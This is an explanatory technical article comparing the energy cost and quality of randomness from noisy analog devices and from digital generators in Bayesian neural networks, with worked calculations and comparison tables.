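A noisy device produces a random value every time a chip reads it, which reduces the resources needed to generate randomness. A random prediction also takes multiplications, conversions between analog and digital signals, calibration and repeated passes through the network, and device noise doesn't reduce these. The size of the saving depends on the resources a good digital generator would have used.

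### What one random prediction costs

Suppose a network makes T passes for each prediction, and its devices need calibrating and reprogramming after every N predictions. The energy per prediction is roughly

$$E = T\,(E_{\text{mult}} + E_{\text{conv}} + E_{\text{draw}}) + \frac{E_{\text{cal}} + E_{\text{prog}}}{N} .$$

The terms multiplied by T are the energy used by the multiplications, the converters and the random draws in a single pass. Suppose a pass uses 100 units of energy, 10 of them for random numbers. If generating those numbers took no energy, the pass would use 90 units. A Bayesian prediction with 20 passes would use 2,000 units, or 1,800 without the energy for random numbers. An ordinary network, which needs one pass and no random numbers, would use 90 units, so the Bayesian prediction would use 20 times as much energy even if its random draws took none.

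Randomness can account for much more than 10 percent of a system's energy. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) considers a digital system that generates a random value for every weight and writes it back to memory. It puts the energy per pass at about 6.2 times that of an ordinary network, with the random values accounting for 84 percent of the total. If the random values took no energy, 20 passes would use 20 times the energy of one ordinary pass instead of 124 times. Part of the extra energy goes to moving the values, which any generator placed beside the weights avoids, whether it uses device noise or ordinary transistors.

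The converters run on every pass, and Bonnet and colleagues say the analog-to-digital ones typically use the most energy in analog in-memory chips. Calibration also takes time, because measuring the spread of one device to within 5 percent requires about 200 readings. At 100 nanoseconds per reading, calibrating a million devices takes 20 seconds if the chip reads them one at a time, and it may have to be repeated if the temperature changes.

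Reducing the number of passes can save far more than cheaper draws. Klein uses a method called the probabilistic forward pass, which treats weights and signals as normally distributed and calculates their means and variances directly. If a weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its input has mean m and standard deviation v, their product has mean μm and variance

$$\mu^2 v^2 + \sigma^2 m^2 + \sigma^2 v^2 .$$

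For a weight of 0.5 ± 0.1 and an input of 2 ± 0.2, the product is 1 ± 0.22. One pass of such calculations replaces all the sampling. The result is approximate because real signals are not exactly normal. On embedded ARM processors, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than a simple sampling implementation. An ensemble whose members share every layer except the last was faster still.

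### What the published figures compare

The largest savings reported for noisy hardware come from very different comparisons.

| Hardware | Reported result | Compared with | Basis | Supporting circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament memristors, Bonnet and colleagues | 0.7–2.5 nanojoules per heartbeat | 170 microjoules on a microcontroller, 9–80 on an embedded graphics processor | Memristor figure estimated, others measured | Input, output analysis and transfers between arrays left out |
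| Magnetic domain wall, Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 times less energy per random number, at similar speed | A generator made of 28-nanometre transistors | Partly measured, partly estimated | Covers the generator only |
| Transistor p-bits, Jelinčič and colleagues | About 10,000 times less energy per image | Conventional image generators on a graphics processor | Random-bit circuit measured, the rest modelled | Biasing, clock and communication between cells estimated |

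Bonnet and colleagues' memristor estimate is at least 3,600 times lower than the best result for the graphics processor, which processed 100 heartbeats at once. But the programs on the conventional processors only multiplied and added, without generating random numbers. The saving therefore comes from multiplying inside the memory, and an analog chip running several ordinary networks should save about as much. The memristors' randomness does help by making precise programming less important.

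For the domain-wall device, Wang and colleagues report an improvement of seven orders of magnitude in the product of area, time and energy. Most of it comes from area, where they claim five orders of magnitude. The thousandfold energy saving applies to generating one random number. In the illustrative network above, it would cut the energy used for randomness from 10 units to 0.01, and the energy for the whole pass from 100 units to 90.01.

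Jelinčič and colleagues calculate the energy of their image generator from the number of denoising steps, the number of updates per step, the number of cells and the energy per cell update. For eight steps on a 70-by-70 grid, with 250 updates per step and 2 femtojoules per cell (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule), this gives

$$8 \times 250 \times 4{,}900 \times 2\ \text{fJ} \approx 20\ \text{nJ} .$$

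Updating the whole grid takes about 200 nanoseconds, so an image would take about 0.4 milliseconds. The energy estimate for the graphics processor is the number of operations divided by the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which understates its real consumption and so favors the conventional hardware. However, the two systems run different kinds of model, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of noisy transistors. A better control would be a digital chip performing the same p-bit updates with pseudo-random bits.

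The advantage also shrinks on harder images. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Jelinčič and colleagues used a conventional neural network for part of the work. They estimate that the combined system would use about a tenth of the energy of a purely conventional one. The conventional part uses most of that energy, which limits the saving.

Physical samplers also face a trade-off. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Coles and Perarnau-Llobet (2026) derive general limits on the product of energy, time and inaccuracy, and note that the field had lacked a theory of the resources such sampling requires. Borras and colleagues studied the quality of predictions from photonic Bayesian networks but did not measure energy or delay. Camsari, whose group built the million-p-bit digital machine, still considers it an open question whether randomness-based hardware can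 beat conventional machines "in cost and speed on the tasks it suits".

### Digital generators for the same network

Digital generators now need much less hardware. *TreeGRNG* (Crols, Paim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a normally distributed number by repeatedly choosing between two halves of a range. It first chooses between negative and positive, with equal probability. If the result is positive, it then chooses between 0–2 and 2–4 standard deviations, and should pick the lower half about 95 percent of the time. The circuit makes each choice by comparing a pseudo-random number with a fixed threshold, so it needs no multiplier or lookup table. Eight choices give an 8-bit result.

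Crols and colleagues used design software to estimate the energy at 2.1 to 2.5 femtojoules per draw in a 45-nanometre process, but did not make a chip. The estimate excludes the adder and multiplier needed to scale each draw to a chosen mean and spread.

Enciso and colleagues combine a digital generator with differences between devices. They program 16 ferroelectric transistors once, leaving each in a random but fixed state. For every draw, a digital pseudo-random circuit selects eight of them and adds their currents. There are 12,870 possible selections, and the sums approximate a normal distribution. The generator uses 0.64 femtojoules per draw, including the selection. The fabricated chip in *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026) also relies on manufacturing differences, which outweigh thermal noise in its circuit.

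A rough calculation compares these generators on the same task. The heartbeat network of Bonnet and colleagues has 656 weights, so ten passes require 6,560 random numbers. Its multiplications use an estimated 700 to 2,500 picojoules (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules).

| Generator | Energy per draw | Energy for 6,560 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ferroelectric devices with digital selector, Enciso and colleagues | 0.64 fJ | 4 pJ |
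| Purely digital, Crols and colleagues | 2.12 fJ | 14 pJ |
| Fabricated 65-nanometre chip | 16.3 fJ | 107 pJ |
| Earlier 65-nanometre design | 360 fJ | 2,362 pJ |

Enciso and colleagues report a 560-fold improvement over earlier work, which corresponds to a baseline of about 360 femtojoules. The advantage over the purely digital generator is about threefold. That would save this network 10 picojoules, less than 2 percent of the lower estimate of the energy used by its multiplications. The figures come from different manufacturing processes, and some are simulated while others are measured, so a threefold difference may not hold in real chips.

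The choice of baseline matters in older work too. *All-Spin Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) cites a conventional generator that used 528.69 milliwatts to produce 64 numbers in parallel. Assuming each of the 64 outputs delivered 200 million numbers a second, a draw would take 41 picojoules, nearly 20,000 times the figure for TreeGRNG. Complete Bayesian networks with digital randomness were practical by then. In *VIBNN* (2018), Cai, Ren and colleagues ran one on a programmable chip at about 320,000 images a second, using as little as 19 microjoules per image.

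The better argument for device noise is that it acts on every weight at once. The pipelined TreeGRNG circuit makes about 3 billion random draws a second and occupies the area of about 1,000 simple logic gates. One circuit would take 22 microseconds per pass to supply a 256-by-256 array. Giving each of the 65,536 weights its own circuit would take far more area than the array itself. Devices small enough to fit beside every weight avoid this tradeoff between time and area, if their random values are good enough.

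### How imperfect randomness distorts the answer

**Correlation over time** reduces how much each reading adds to an estimate. In the transistor circuit of Jelinčič and colleagues, the correlation decays over about 100 nanoseconds. If a chip reads the circuit every 100 nanoseconds, successive readings have a correlation of about 0.37, and 100 of them estimate an average only as well as 46 independent readings would. Waiting 300 nanoseconds between readings lowers the correlation to 0.05 and raises the equivalent number to about 90, but the run takes three times as long.

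**Correlation between devices** changes the spread of the prediction. In the ferroelectric design, all the arrays in a block share one selector, so two arrays whose devices happen to have similar states produce similar numbers. If the states are independent, the typical correlation between two arrays of 16 devices is about 0.26, positive or negative, and it stays the same for every draw. Two weights that each add noise of 0.10 would then give a combined noise of about 0.16 or 0.12, instead of the 0.14 expected without correlation. Enciso and colleagues measured a correlation of only −0.014 between successive draws from one array, but that test does not rule out correlation between arrays. Taking more draws would not remove this error, but using separate selectors would, though this would require more circuitry.

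**Bias** also remains after averaging. A p-bit with an input of zero should give +1 half the time, but an unwanted offset of 0.1 raises this to 55 percent, however many samples the user collects. Errors that change sign are less harmful. In simulations based on the manganite nanowire, Wang and colleagues drew a new error from a zero-mean distribution whenever the input changed. Even the less stable p-bits then approached the right answer as the number of measurements grew.

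Calibration can remove an offset only while conditions stay the same. The nanowire's response was nearly unchanged after 14 days of repeated switching, but a change in temperature alone can move its probability from 0 to 1. Bonnet and colleagues found that their memristor network tolerated drift well because it relies on a representative set of weights rather than exact values. They also trained it on conductances measured six seconds after programming for filament devices and a day after programming for phase-change memory.

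**Limits on the mean and standard deviation** of the weights can make a network too uncertain. The photonic machine that Borras and colleagues simulated can produce additive noise only with a standard deviation between 0.520 and 0.789, so a weight that should have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets at least five times that. The machine also sets these values imprecisely, with typical errors of 0.11 in the mean and 0.053 in the standard deviation. Training can compensate for such limits only if the hardware can still represent a suitable distribution.

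**Wear** matters when every draw requires reprogramming the device. Enciso and colleagues measured how ferroelectric transistors degrade and concluded that the range of their random outputs would halve within 30,000 rewrites. At one rewrite every 100 nanoseconds, that takes 3 milliseconds. Suppose the score for "cat" should average 2 with a spread of 2, so that 84 percent of draws favour "cat". Halving the spread raises that to 98 percent, which makes the network look much more certain than it should. Recalibrating could compensate for a while, but not after the device stops switching. The digital selector avoids the problem because it never rewrites the devices.

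Bayesian networks tolerate some defects in their random numbers. The ferroelectric generator's output follows the normal curve closely, but it fails two standard tests of normality and a set of cryptographic tests. Enciso and colleagues argue that the coarse rounding of each weight's spread hides such small errors. A user who needs calibrated probabilities should still compare the finished network with a software version that uses good random numbers, because testing the generator alone may miss errors shared between weights.

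### Precise chips with noise added back

Other engineers are trying to eliminate the noise that a defence relies on. Mannocci and colleagues review ways to get precise results from imprecise analog arrays. One way is to program a matrix, measure the errors and store a correction in additional devices. If a device should conduct 30 microsiemens but conducts 31, the correction is −1. If the correction is stored as −20 and the result is divided by 20, an error of 1 microsiemens in the correcting device adds only 0.05 microsiemens to the total. This removes most of the fixed error, but the first device's read noise remains.

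Error-correcting codes can also catch large errors caused by fresh noise. For systems of linear equations, a digital processor can repeatedly calculate the error remaining in the analog answer and send it back. According to the review, Le Gallo and colleagues used this method with 4-bit analog arrays to reach an accuracy of one part in a million.

A chip can compute more precisely by splitting numbers across several arrays, which takes area and moves more data, or by repeated correction, which takes time. Mannocci and colleagues point out that neural networks tolerate errors relatively well, while scientific computing and telecommunications do not. A company building chips only for neural networks may therefore stop at moderate precision and leave some noise in place. That noise adds nothing to the chip's cost, but the owner cannot switch it off for ordinary images or keep its strength constant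 as the chip warms and ages.

With a precise chip and a separate noise source, the designer can choose the noise level and change it later. Generating noise for a defence need not take much energy. In the IBM team's simulations, noise on the outputs protected better than noise on the weights at the same loss of clean accuracy. A 256-by-256 array has 65,536 weights but only 256 outputs, so output noise needs one random draw for every 256 multiplications. At 2.12 femtojoules per draw, that is about 0.5 picojoules for the whole array, excluding the energy needed to scale the noise and add it to the signal. The added noise still lowers clean accuracy.

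Designers can also control randomness on an imprecise chip. *ASSERT* (2026) addresses diffusion models on analog hardware whose errors persist from one step to the next. It adjusts how much randomness the sampling algorithm adds at each step, so the useful noise comes from the algorithm rather than the devices.

A defence needs a better random number generator than a Bayesian network does. The selector in the ferroelectric design uses a 16-bit shift register, which has only 65,535 usable states. An attacker who worked out the current state could predict every later draw. Thermal noise has no such state to recover, but a chip can get the same benefit by using a small amount of thermal noise to seed a cryptographic generator. Even the manganite nanowire, which switches once every 3 to 4 milliseconds, could supply a 256-bit seed in about a second, though a source that works at room temperature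 would be more practical.
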